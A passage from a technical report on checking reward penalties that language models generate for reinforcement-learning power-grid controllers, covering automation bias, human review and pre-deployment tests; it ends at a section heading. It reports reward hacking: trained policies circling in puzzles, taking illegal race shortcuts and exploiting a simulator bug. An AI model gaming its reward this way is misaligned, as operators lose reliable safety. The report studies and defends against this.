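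The shape of the penalty determines how heavily severe violations count relative to mild ones. The table compares one bus at 0.85 with ten buses at 0.94, each for a single step.

| Measure | One bus at 0.85 | Ten buses at 0.94 | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute penalty | 0.10 | 0.10 | Equal |
| Squared penalty | 0.01 | 0.001 | The one severe violation, by a factor of 10 |
| Violation count | 1 | 10 | The ten mild violations, by a factor of 10 |

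The absolute and squared penalties would both pass RL2's self-check because both grow with the violation, but the test after training only counts violations. A policy could therefore learn from a squared penalty that the severe violation is ten times worse, then be tested on a measure that scores it as ten times better. With a threshold of five violations, the program would label the penalty functions "good" in the severe case and "bad" in the mild one. Most operators would probably disagree, since 0.85 can disconnect sensitive equipment and few customers would notice 0.94, and it would take only one sentence to ask them.

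### What tuning by hand teaches

An engineer tuning by hand trains a policy, looks at the results, changes the penalty weight and tries again. If raising the weight removes every violation except those at the end of one line on winter evenings, the engineer learns that the battery there is too small and that no penalty will fix the problem. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators develop this type of knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it works. She expected people who learned it in a classroom, without practical exercises, to understand and remember little of it.

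Tuning by hand also gives someone a reason to look at every run. If the batteries were needlessly charging and discharging every quarter of an hour, that person could see it in the plots, even if all the voltages were within the band. RL2's feedback to the language model would show this only as a higher cost, if at all.

The engineer can then explain the rule, for example by saying that the weight is 5,000 because at 2,000 the voltage at the last bus sagged every evening. A language model can also produce an explanation, but it may be no more than plausible. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) lists twelve ways engineers can rely too much on AI-generated software tests. One is accepting a plausible reason. Another is treating summaries as sufficient evidence without checking their relevance, as an operator would by reading "no violations on the typical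 day" as evidence about a freezing evening. The list is conceptual and not yet supported by data, but most of it applies to generated penalties with little change.

### The case against tuning by hand

Manual tuning has its own faults. Most of the reinforcement learning specialists in the survey mentioned earlier considered their own rewards suboptimal. In *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on AI in safety engineering, Siddique (2026) expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) for the same system, and regards this as legitimate disagreement. But a company with five similar networks could end up with five different penalties for the same violation and no reason for the differences. Bainbridge also warned that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, and noted that people who had collected figures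 on this were reluctant to publish them.

The reasons for hand-tuned numbers are also easy to lose. An engineer who tries forty weights may save only the last and later leave the company. RL2 keeps a running history of each set of functions and each feedback message, so a later reader can see what every version did in the test. That is probably a better record than most engineers keep, although it contains only the model's stated reasons for each change.

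Some operators, such as the new network operators that RL2 is meant to help, have no skill to lose. Their realistic alternative may be a penalty designed by a consultant, which they would understand no better.

Automation could free time for review. Shah (2026) argues in the trade-magazine article *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety* that AI is valuable partly because it lets safety staff spend more time in the field, but gives no measurements. Siddique expects managers who see a draft finished in minutes to shorten the schedule instead. Either could happen, so an operator who wants the saved hours to go into review has to reserve them in advance.

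### Evidence from automated operation

Human-factors researchers have studied a similar trade-off since the 1970s, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. Bainbridge described its basic form in process plants, where designers automate whatever is easy to automate and leave operators the rest, usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails. But manual skill deteriorates without use, so operators are out of practice when they have to take over, which is when conditions are hardest. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. She argues from existing studies and examples and does not estimate how large these losses are.

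*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes how much a machine has taken over by separating four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different level, from suggesting options to acting without asking. The paper adds that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

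In RL2, the operator supplies information at the start. Software then analyses the test results, chooses the next penalty and trains a policy with it, and the operator cannot veto any of these steps. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool for transmission grids, as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a grid control room. Unlike RL2, GridOptions offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines and leaves them in full control. A version of RL2 that worked this way would train a policy with each of three penalties, show the operator the resulting costs and worst voltages, and let the operator choose.

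Some evidence suggests that this difference matters. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise their own 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which compared higher and lower degrees of automation on the same task. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked, and with worse performance after it failed. The average rank correlations, on a scale from −1 to +1, were:

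| Measure | Studies | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the system's state | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |

The pattern was stronger in six studies where the automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, though at most three of the six studies measured the latter. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by statistical significance, so the correlations show how consistently the results pointed in one direction but give little indication of how much performance changed.

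In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. The correlations with routine performance in those four were −0.82, 0, 0 and +1, which average close to zero. Only one of the four measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

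Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation in this experiment never failed. It guided crews through tests of a pressure-relief system, and the fault was in one of that system's valves. They also note that the experiment had only eight crews in each condition and didn't measure routine performance, and that the crews' own ratings did show the expected trend. They conclude that the question of complex real work "remains an open issue".

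Their point about the valve matters for generated penalties because a penalty that is too weak is a fault in the automation itself, a case the nuclear experiment left out. Most of the evidence on that case comes from students doing laboratory tasks. A utility should therefore expect its operators to become somewhat less able to cope with a bad penalty, but no one can yet say how much less.

### Evidence from people reviewing AI output

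Someone reviewing a generated penalty can make an error of commission by accepting something wrong, such as a weight that is too low, or an error of omission by overlooking something missing, such as a line-temperature limit the model left out. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can cause both.

Recent experiments have mostly measured commission errors and found modest rates. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports automation bias in about 7% of cases in a pathology experiment. AI advice still improved overall performance, but time pressure seemed to make the bias more harmful. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compares people from the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task in which AI advice could contradict their first answer. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one group (143 cases) and 3.9% in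 the other (20 cases).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra work and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Accepting a generated penalty may take one click, while rejecting it may mean writing an explanation and waiting for another training run. An operator can reduce this imbalance by requiring a short written reason for acceptance too.

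Professional reviewers may do better than these figures suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Where experts did tasks that matched their own work, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent. An engineer reviewing a penalty for a familiar network is closer to these experts than to the online workers, unless reviews are so frequent that the engineer starts to rush them.

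*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports a control-room experiment in which 92 volunteers, mainly chemical engineering students, handled three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group of 23 had no support. The other groups had filtered alarms, filtered alarms with on-screen procedures, or filtered alarms with on-screen procedures and AI advice. The experiment does not measure overreliance, because the groups differed only in the kind of support they received and it did not compare good advice with bad.

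None of these experiments had engineers approve generated safety specifications, but Siddique offers a theory of what would happen if they did. The AI draft would set the categories in which engineers think, and checking it would take time they could have spent looking for other hazards. Engineers would also doubt any hazard they found that was missing from the draft, and managers would shorten the schedule. Siddique argues that these four effects multiply. If, for illustration, each left 80% of an engineer's ability to find hazards, together they would leave 0.8⁴, or 41%. Siddique's own figure is an estimate that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the draft.

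The quality of the drafts matters too. In one test Siddique cites, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. In another, only 19% to 37% of the hazard scenarios from four language models were valid. Current models probably do better. Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, where AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities.

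*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses a calculation to argue for AI as a second reviewer. If an engineer finds 80% of the hazards, an AI system finds 70%, and their errors are unrelated, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. This works only if the engineer searches independently, so the order of work can determine whether the AI helps or harms. An engineer who reads the AI's list first and adds nothing to it will miss 30%, compared with 20% when working alone. To get back to 20%, the engineer would have to find a third of the hazards missing from the list, since 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2.

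### From operating a system to specifying one

Approving a penalty differs from running a plant, so some of this evidence applies better than the rest. The findings about attention and speed apply poorly, because an engineer reviewing a penalty can take a week and does not have to react to anything. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour, and she notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. These limits do apply when someone has to supervise the finished controller.

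The loss of understanding probably also occurs when people approve specifications, and it could be worse there. A control-room operator sees the result of an action within minutes. Someone who approves penalties may approve dozens before one causes trouble in service, and so gets very little of the feedback that Bainbridge considered necessary. A wrong penalty also has wider effects than an operator's wrong action, because it affects every decision the policy makes rather than a single event.

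Bainbridge raised another problem that applies here. If a company uses a computer because human judgement is inadequate for a decision, the person checking that decision has "an impossible task". An engineer can't tell by reading the code whether 5,000 is the right weight, especially if the language model arrived at it after many training runs. The check becomes possible when the software converts its choice into a quantity the engineer can judge, such as a price of 3 euros for leaving a bus at 0.93 for a quarter of an hour.

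### A rule for dividing the decisions

A person should make every decision about how much a violation matters, and write each one down before seeing any generated function. Software can make the decisions that someone can check against what was written. For the power network, the decisions are divided as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Limits and hazards | Operator | List the hazards, then ask the language model what is missing |
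| Price of a violation | Operator | Give a minimum price for a few cases, such as one bus at 0.93 for 15 minutes |
| Severe against mild violations | Operator | Rank a few pairs, such as one bus at 0.85 and ten at 0.94 |
| Test days and acceptable violations | Operator | Choose them before generation starts, and limit depth as well as number |
| Penalty shape and weight | Language model | Write any function that respects the prices and rankings |
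| Revision during training | Language model | Change the function freely within the same bounds and below a ceiling on operating cost |
| Revision after a failure in service | Operator, using the model's proposals | Record what failed, then decide whether a price, a ranking or a limit was wrong |

The operator's list comes before the AI draft because of the calculation about missed hazards. Siddique describes this order as one of four ways to divide the work and expects it to keep the AI draft from narrowing the engineer's search. Engineers may still give up a correct finding when the AI disagrees, so the operator should keep the original list.

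The prices are minimums because training is imperfect, and a policy may need a penalty well above the true price of a violation before it reliably avoids violations. Finding that penalty is tedious work that suits a language model. The ceiling on operating cost guards against penalties that are too high. On RL2's larger network, the cost rose by 18% between the first and final functions, and an operator with a 10% ceiling would have had to approve or reject that rise.

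Some operators will find it hard to name a price, but they can start with a range. If an operator is sure only that the violation should cost between 2 and 50 euros, a short program can run each function on the listed cases, convert the results to euros, and reject any function whose results fall outside that range. The operator can narrow the range after seeing how different prices affect the voltages.

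Under this division, the engineer still gets less practice than when tuning by hand. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) argues that better automated checking reduces the return on human checking skill, so people have less reason to keep it up. The paper is about reviewing AI-produced research, and it cautions that evidence from medicine and aviation does not establish that the same thing happens in that setting. That evidence does not establish it for penalties either, but the remedy takes little enough effort to adopt without waiting for proof. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Similarly, an engineer could tune one penalty by hand on the simulator every year, before seeing the generated version, and then explain the differences between the two.

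## Testing a generated penalty before use

Once the operator has written down prices, rankings and test days, an engineer can test a generated penalty against them. The six tests below are ordered from least to most resource-intensive. The first four need no training, so they can rule out a bad penalty before anyone starts a training run.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
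| Read the code | Missing hazards, wrong limits or units, payments for the wrong thing | How the terms trade off over a whole day |
| Plot the penalty across the limit | Wrong signs, flat stretches, jumps, undefined values | Whether the penalty is large enough |
| Compute when a violation pays | Weights that are too low | Effects on later steps |
| Rank recorded runs | Trade-offs that the operator disagrees with | Behaviour absent from the recordings |
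| Train several policies | Exploitation, and results that depend on luck | Conditions absent from the test days |
| Search for bad cases on unseen days | Failures in rare conditions | Anything the simulator leaves out |

### Reading the code and plotting the penalty

The engineer should read the code with the operator's list of hazards at hand, find the line that penalizes each hazard, and check its limit and units. It helps to know the usual mistakes. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty rewards by hand and sorted the faults into three types:

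- Misweighting: the reward contains the right quantities but gives one of them too little weight.
- Ontological error: the reward measures a stand-in, such as average traffic speed instead of commute time. Code that penalizes the average voltage of a network would treat two buses at 0.90 and 1.10 as a perfect 1.00.
- Scope error: the reward measures the right quantity in too few places. A city that monitors only its highways can push congestion onto local streets, and code that covers only the buses near the substation can do the same with low voltage.

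Someone who knows the network can often see the last two in the code. Misweighting usually takes a calculation.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, found two recurring faults in rewards that a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote for grid-world puzzles. In "reward flooding", small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing the task. In the other, the code misuses the simulator, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. A fuller prompt largely prevents this second fault. When the prompt described every action and variable, all the generated functions passed an automatic validity check. An operator should therefore give the language model a complete list of measurements with their names and units.

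Some faults appear only when the reader adds up the terms. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists a reward that Claude wrote for a humanoid robot learning to run among its observed failures. If each posture score is at most 1, the robot can earn 2.3 points per step by standing upright, at the right height and facing forward. Moving forward adds less than 3.5 points, and only while the robot's posture is good, but a fall that ends the episode subtracts at least 8. The paper suggests that this design may weaken the signal the robot needs to discover walking. A heavy voltage penalty could similarly lead a controller to leave the batteries idle.

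People often misjudge how per-step rewards add up. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 experts write rewards for a simulated creature that has to drink before it can eat. The goal was to keep it fed, and 83% of the experts set the numbers by judging how good each situation was on its own. One gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, which seems reasonable for a halfway stage, but the best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever. A reader can guard against this by multiplying every per-step term by the number of steps in a day. A bonus of 0.01 per step for a charged battery comes to 0.96 over 96 steps, which may be more than the battery could save by discharging.

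Next, the engineer plots the penalty for one bus from 0.80 to 1.20. RL2's self-check covers only whether the penalty grows with the violation, while a plot also shows where it starts and how steeply it rises. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) uses a penalty with three numbers to get right:

penalty = κ × sum over buses of max(|v − 1| − deadband, 0)^p

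With a deadband of 0.05, the curve should rise from zero below 0.95 and above 1.05. If someone mistypes the deadband as 0.5, the curve stays at zero across the whole plot. An exponent p of 1 gives the absolute penalty, and 2 gives the squared one. The plot would also show whether the penalty is capped. If it stops growing below 0.90, a policy that lets the value fall to 0.90 incurs no further penalty for letting it fall to 0.80.

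### Computing when a violation pays

Suppose the generated penalty is 1,000 × violation², averaged over 33 buses. One bus is at 0.93 against a limit of 0.95, and the others are inside the band. To find out what the violation saves, the engineer runs the same time step twice in the simulator, once with the bus held at 0.95 and once with it at 0.93. Say the difference is 0.05 cost units. The penalty is

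1,000 × 0.02² / 33 = 0.012

so breaking the limit earns the policy a net 0.038. This function grows with severity, and its plot looks fine. For the penalty to outweigh the saving, the weight must exceed

0.05 × 33 / 0.02² = 4,125

As in the earlier 33-bus example, most of the problem comes from averaging over the buses. The required weight rises with the number of buses, so the engineer must recalculate it whenever the network grows. If the penalty used a sum instead, as in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, the weight would need to exceed only 125.

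This test should cover more than one depth of violation, because a squared penalty can make a deep violation unprofitable while a shallow one still pays off. If the saving is proportional to the depth, at 2.5 cost units per unit of voltage, then a weight of 4,125 removes the profit at 0.93 but not at 0.94, where the violation saves 0.025 and incurs a penalty of 0.0125. The most profitable voltage under this weight is 0.94. Raising the weight tenfold moves it only to 0.949, and no weight on a squared penalty moves it all the way to the limit. With an absolute penalty, any weight above 82.5 makes violations of every depth unprofitable. An engineer who wants to keep the squared shape can start the penalty slightly inside the limit, at 0.955 for example, and treat the difference as a safety margin.

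This one-step sum ignores later effects. With a weight of 5,000, the penalty at 0.93 is 0.061, which is more than the 0.05 saved. But if the saving comes from not discharging a battery, the stored energy might save another 0.03 at the evening peak. The violation would then save 0.08 in total, more than the penalty. The opposite can also happen if a saving now leads to a larger cost later. The one-step calculation is still worth doing first because it takes minutes and catches gross errors, but close cases require a comparison of whole days.

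### Ranking recorded runs

An operator can make that comparison without choosing any numbers. The operator ranks a few recorded days from best to worst, and the engineer checks whether the generated reward puts them in the same order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure the agreement with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

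P is the number of pairs of runs that have the same order in the operator's ranking and under the reward, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number that tie only in the operator's ranking. The result ranges from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

The table applies the penalty from the previous example to four recorded days.

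| Day | Operator's rank | Operating cost | Voltage | Penalty | Cost plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 15.00 | In the band | 0 | 15.00 |
| B | 2 | 15.20 | In the band | 0 | 15.20 |
| C | 3 | 15.00 | One bus at 0.93 for 4 steps | 0.05 | 15.05 |
| D | 4 | 14.80 | One bus at 0.85 for 8 steps | 2.42 | 17.22 |

Four runs make six pairs. Five are in the operator's order, but C scores better than B, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. At a weight of 4,125, B and C tie and the coefficient is 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91. At a weight of 5,000, the coefficient reaches 1.

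The coefficient doesn't distinguish serious disagreements from trivial ones. Reversing A and B, two days without violations, would also give 0.67 but would matter much less for safety. The engineer should therefore report the reversed pairs along with the score.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had studied or worked with reinforcement learning. The participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs and repeatedly chose the better of two rewards. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time with only the rewards to go on, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. Muslimani and colleagues put the improvement at 41%. They also report that the coefficient cut mental workload by a factor of 1.5 and that 82% of participants preferred having it. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look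 at the reward function" and guess the result.

These effects are large, but the setting was easy. The task used the same toy world of food and water as Booth and colleagues, on a grid of 16 squares. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, so it contained no human doubts or mistakes, and the study did not count the time taken to produce it. The participants were practitioners. A plant operator would do the expert's part of the work, which the study did not test.

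In a follow-up somewhat closer to real use, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated Moon landing, guided by a person's judgments of 148 pairs of video clips. Policies trained with the final weights touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the coefficient, and in 20% otherwise. Designers who saw the coefficient also reported 30% less workload, though they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average. Each group had five or six people, so the uncertainty is wide.

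Small rankings may also be unreliable. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used the coefficient to discard unpromising rewards for a racing game before training. Its predictions of which rewards would produce better drivers were comfortably above chance only after about 100 comparisons. Ranking 15 runs yields 105 pairs, but these contain less information than 105 separate judgments of different runs.

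Above all, a ranking can't reveal a failure that none of the runs contains. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies rewards that agree fairly well with the true goal in the situations a reference policy visits. In other situations, the reward and the goal can differ by any amount, and a policy strongly optimized for the reward may end up there. If no recorded day includes an overloaded line, a penalty that ignores overloads can still have a coefficient of 1. The test should therefore include bad runs. Muslimani and colleagues get varied runs by recording half-trained policies that learned from different rewards, and an operator can add simulated versions of past incidents.

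### Training several policies

A penalty that passes these tests can still produce a bad policy, and one good policy may be luck. If a fifth of the policies trained with a penalty are unsafe, there is a 33% chance that five training runs will all produce safe policies (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) and an 11% chance that ten will.

The number of training runs needed depends on the task. On one of the grid-world puzzles that Wang and colleagues used, the standard deviation of the success rate was 47.5 percentage points between generated rewards and 0.3 between training runs with the same reward. In robot control, a larger share of the variation came from training than in the puzzle. Voltage control uses continuous actions, as the robot tasks do, so it probably needs more repeated runs than the puzzles.

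The engineer also has to decide whether to approve one trained policy or the penalty used to train it. Cardenoso and Caarls found that some of their rewards produced an excellent policy with the random seed used during the search but poor policies with new seeds. This is acceptable if the operator will install that one policy and test it thoroughly, but it is a serious problem if the operator expects to retrain with the same penalty next year.

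Changing the learning algorithm can cause similar problems. Booth and colleagues define reward overfitting as tuning a reward so closely to one algorithm or group of settings that it does worse than an alternative across the wider range. They ranked 5,196 rewards under two values of the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and found the two rankings almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had overfitted. One discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031. A language model that revises a penalty after each training run could overfit in the same way, so the final runs should use the algorithm and settings planned for service, and should be repeated if either changes.

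The size of the policy also matters. Pan and colleagues trained policies of different sizes on their nine faulty rewards. In five cases, true performance fell as the score on the faulty reward rose, and in four of those the behavior changed abruptly at a certain size. In a highway simulation that rewarded average speed, small policies let a car merge from the ramp. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the other cars from slowing down and raised the average speed but left the car's passengers stuck. An engineer who tests a penalty with a small network to save time, then trains a larger one for service, could miss such a change.

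Rewards written by language models have led to similar behavior. One reward function in the study by Wang and colleagues gave 0.02 points for each step forward in a puzzle that required finding a key and opening a door. If finishing gives 1 point, 50 steps in any direction earn the same reward. The trained policy walked in circles and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time.

In the Gran Turismo study, some drivers gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, so Ma and colleagues added time spent off the track to their evaluation. They then ran the whole design process ten times with comments from a person and ten times with comments from a language model. All ten final drivers met the limits on collisions and time off the track when a person commented on the best driver after each round, compared with three when a language model wrote the comments. Ten runs of each version is a small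 sample, but the gap is large, and the person had to write only one set of comments per round.

These cases come from puzzles and games, and a power network offers fewer ways to exploit a reward. The equivalent would be a policy that keeps one remote bus permanently at 0.93 because the violation barely changes the average. Wang and colleagues check for exploitation with a rule that flags any policy whose average reward is above 0.5 while its success rate is below 20%. For a voltage controller, a similar rule could flag a policy whose reward keeps rising during training while a separately written count of violations does not fall. Such flags can be wrong. On one puzzle, removing the rule raised the success rate from 71% to 100%, apparently because false alarms had led the language model to rewrite good functions. An engineer should therefore look at the flagged policy's behavior before changing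 anything.

### Searching for bad cases on unseen days

The test days should play no part in the design, unlike RL2's typical day, and they have to be difficult. In the study by Booth and colleagues, 83% of the experts' rewards encouraged the right behavior when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. Testing only the easy layout would have passed 11 faulty rewards out of 30.

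For a power network, the easy test case is a mild weekday with all the equipment working. The test days should also cover each season, the highest and lowest demand on record, sunny holidays, and the loss of each major line or battery. Results should be reported separately because a yearly average can hide a bad month. Zhang and colleagues report monthly results for their transmission grid, where the rate of voltage violations stayed below 0.005 in every month.

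The choice of measurement can also hide a problem. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) tests a controller for batteries and other equipment whose commands go through a correction before they reach the network. It counts the five-minute intervals in which the original command would have pushed a bus voltage outside 0.95 to 1.05 per unit or overloaded a line. Counting only the violations that remain after the correction would make an unsafe policy look safe for as long as the correction works. The paper uses this count to check that a lower cost comes from better scheduling and not from breaking constraints. An operator should also record the lowest voltage and the longest violation.

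If a policy has no violations on 365 randomly chosen days, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.8%, or about three days a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. This calculation assumes that future days will resemble the sample.

A deliberate search can find some of the dangerous days that random testing misses. The engineer starts with the worst day found so far and changes the demand, the sunshine, the initial battery charge or the equipment in service. A program simulates each variation, keeps the ones with the lowest voltages, and varies those again. The search should stay within conditions that could occur, because any controller will fail if demand is ten times the record. The search can show that a dangerous day is possible but not how often one will occur, so the operator needs the random days as well.

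Both methods depend on the simulator, and a policy can exploit the simulator's bugs. In a video game that Pan and colleagues used, some policies found a bug that froze their aircraft at the start of a level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting. If a voltage policy does suspiciously well, the engineer should recalculate a few of its simulated days with a different power-flow program.

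### After a failed test

| Failed test | What to do |
|---|---|
| Reading the code | Correct the hazards, names or units in the prompt and generate a new function. Editing only the code leaves the mistake in place for next time. |
| Plotting | State the required shape in the prompt, or correct the formula by hand. |
| Break-even | Check for averaging, then raise the weight above the highest break-even value found. |
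| Ranking | Show the operator the reversed pairs. The operator decides whether the penalty or the ranking is wrong. |
| Training | Find out whether the penalty or the training is at fault, as described below. |
| Searching | Check whether any schedule could have avoided the violation. If none could, the network needs different equipment or a different limit. |

When a trained policy breaks the limit, the engineer can take a schedule that obeys it, from a conventional optimiser or an experienced operator, and score both schedules with the generated reward. If the policy's schedule scores better, the penalty is wrong, because the policy did what the reward encouraged. If the safe schedule scores better, the policy failed to find it, and the remedy is longer training or a different algorithm. Raising the penalty in that case could make learning harder, as in the humanoid example. Even when the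 weight is too low, raising it in steps while watching the operating cost is safer than multiplying it by a thousand.

If a language model is going to make the repair, the engineer should tell it what went wrong. Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback on two puzzles:

| Feedback to the language model | Success, key and door | Success, corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
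| Scores and a general list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Scores, the list and a specific diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The general list accounts for much of the improvement, and it can be included from the start without extra effort. The benefit of the specific diagnosis is less certain, because the results varied too much between runs to separate it from chance. In a later comparison with three language models, the list was also included in the first attempt, and revising the function brought no statistically reliable gain. Generating four functions and keeping the best was a competitive alternative.

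A person can also make the final adjustment. *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration for Real-Time Optimal Power Flow* (2026) adds expert calibration after the language model's feedback. On both test systems, this produced the lowest violation rate of any trained policy, but a somewhat higher operating cost than the language model's feedback alone.

If exploitation keeps returning in new forms, the engineer can restrict how far the policy departs from current practice. Liu and colleagues train a policy to do well under the worst reward that still has a correlation r with the generated one. They prove that its true performance exceeds that of the reference policy by at least

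r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

where m is the policy's average score under the generated reward, rescaled so that the reference policy averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and χ² measures how much the two policies differ in the situations they visit and the actions they take there. With m = 1 and χ² = 2, the bound is 0.46 for r = 0.9, which guarantees an improvement. For r = 0.5 it is −0.37, which guarantees nothing. The true correlation is unknown, so someone has to assume a value. The guarantee also covers only policies that never do anything the reference policy would not do at least occasionally. For an operator whose present controller is safe but expensive, that restriction may be welcome.

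After any repair, the engineer repeats the tests from the beginning, because a change that fixes the penalty's weight can break its shape. Once a failure on a particular day has led to a new penalty, a good result on that day proves little, because the penalty was revised in response to it. The operator should therefore keep a separate group of test days that neither the engineer nor the language model sees until the end, and replace any that lead to another revision.

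## Checking whether a set of formal rules is sufficient

A system can still be unsafe when every formula matches its written requirement, because the harm can come from something that no rule covers. Reviewers therefore need to check both that each formula means what its author intended (see the section on translation) and that every system that obeys all the rules would stay safe. The second check is harder because reviewers have to consider everything the rules permit, including behaviour that nobody would ask for.

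### Two rules and a harmful run

Suppose demand peaks for one hour and pulls the voltage at the end of a line down to 0.88. A battery can raise it to 0.96, at a cost of one percentage point of charge per minute, and the battery is 90% full when the peak begins. The operator has approved two rules, with times in minutes and one reading per minute:

Rule 1: G[0,59](v < 0.95 → F[0,10](v ≥ 0.95))

Rule 2: G[0,59](charge ≥ 20%)

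In words, whenever the voltage is below 0.95, it gets back to at least 0.95 within 10 minutes, and the battery never drops below 20%. A controller trained to limit battery wear could obey both rules with this schedule:

| Minutes | Battery | Voltage | Charge afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | Off | 0.88 | 90% |
| 9 | Discharging | 0.96 | 89% |
| 10 to 18 | Off | 0.88 | 89% |
| 19 | Discharging | 0.96 | 88% |
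| Same pattern until minute 59 | | | 84% |

The voltage is at 0.88 for 54 of the 60 readings. Both rules still hold, with a robustness of 0.01 for the voltage and 64 percentage points for the charge. But many motors draw more current when the voltage is low, and a pump motor that can tolerate only half an hour at 0.88 would overheat. The controller could have avoided this by discharging the battery throughout the peak, which would have left it at 30%. Rule 1 limits how long each dip lasts, but not how deep it is or how soon the next one starts.

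### Finding the gap by reading

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people can find gaps like this by reading the rules. They recruited 62 people, some with training in formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) and most without. Participants saw maps from a simulated game of capture the flag, each with a set of STL rules for the blue team's movements. Blue wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Participants chose one of three answers:

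- The rules are valid, because blue wins whatever it does within them.
- The rules are invalid, because no plan can satisfy them.
- The rules are invalid, because blue can obey them and still lose.

Each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score 33%, but half of the 60 cases were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

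Participants usually approved the rules, both when they were valid and when blue could obey them and still lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer would make the same mistake with the battery rules by approving them after finding that continuous discharge is safe and satisfies both rules.

Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly whether a case showed the raw formula, an indented English version, or a decision tree, though they preferred the English version. This matters for operators because putting formulas into words is the usual way to help reviewers who can't read the symbols.

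Confidence was also a poor guide to correctness, because participants were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 people who knew formal methods well were equally confident in both cases, although participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher.

Siu and colleagues also searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers claiming that people can interpret temporal-logic specifications. Three of the papers cited supporting research from the social sciences, and none tested the claim on anyone other than their own authors.

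### Asking reviewers to produce examples

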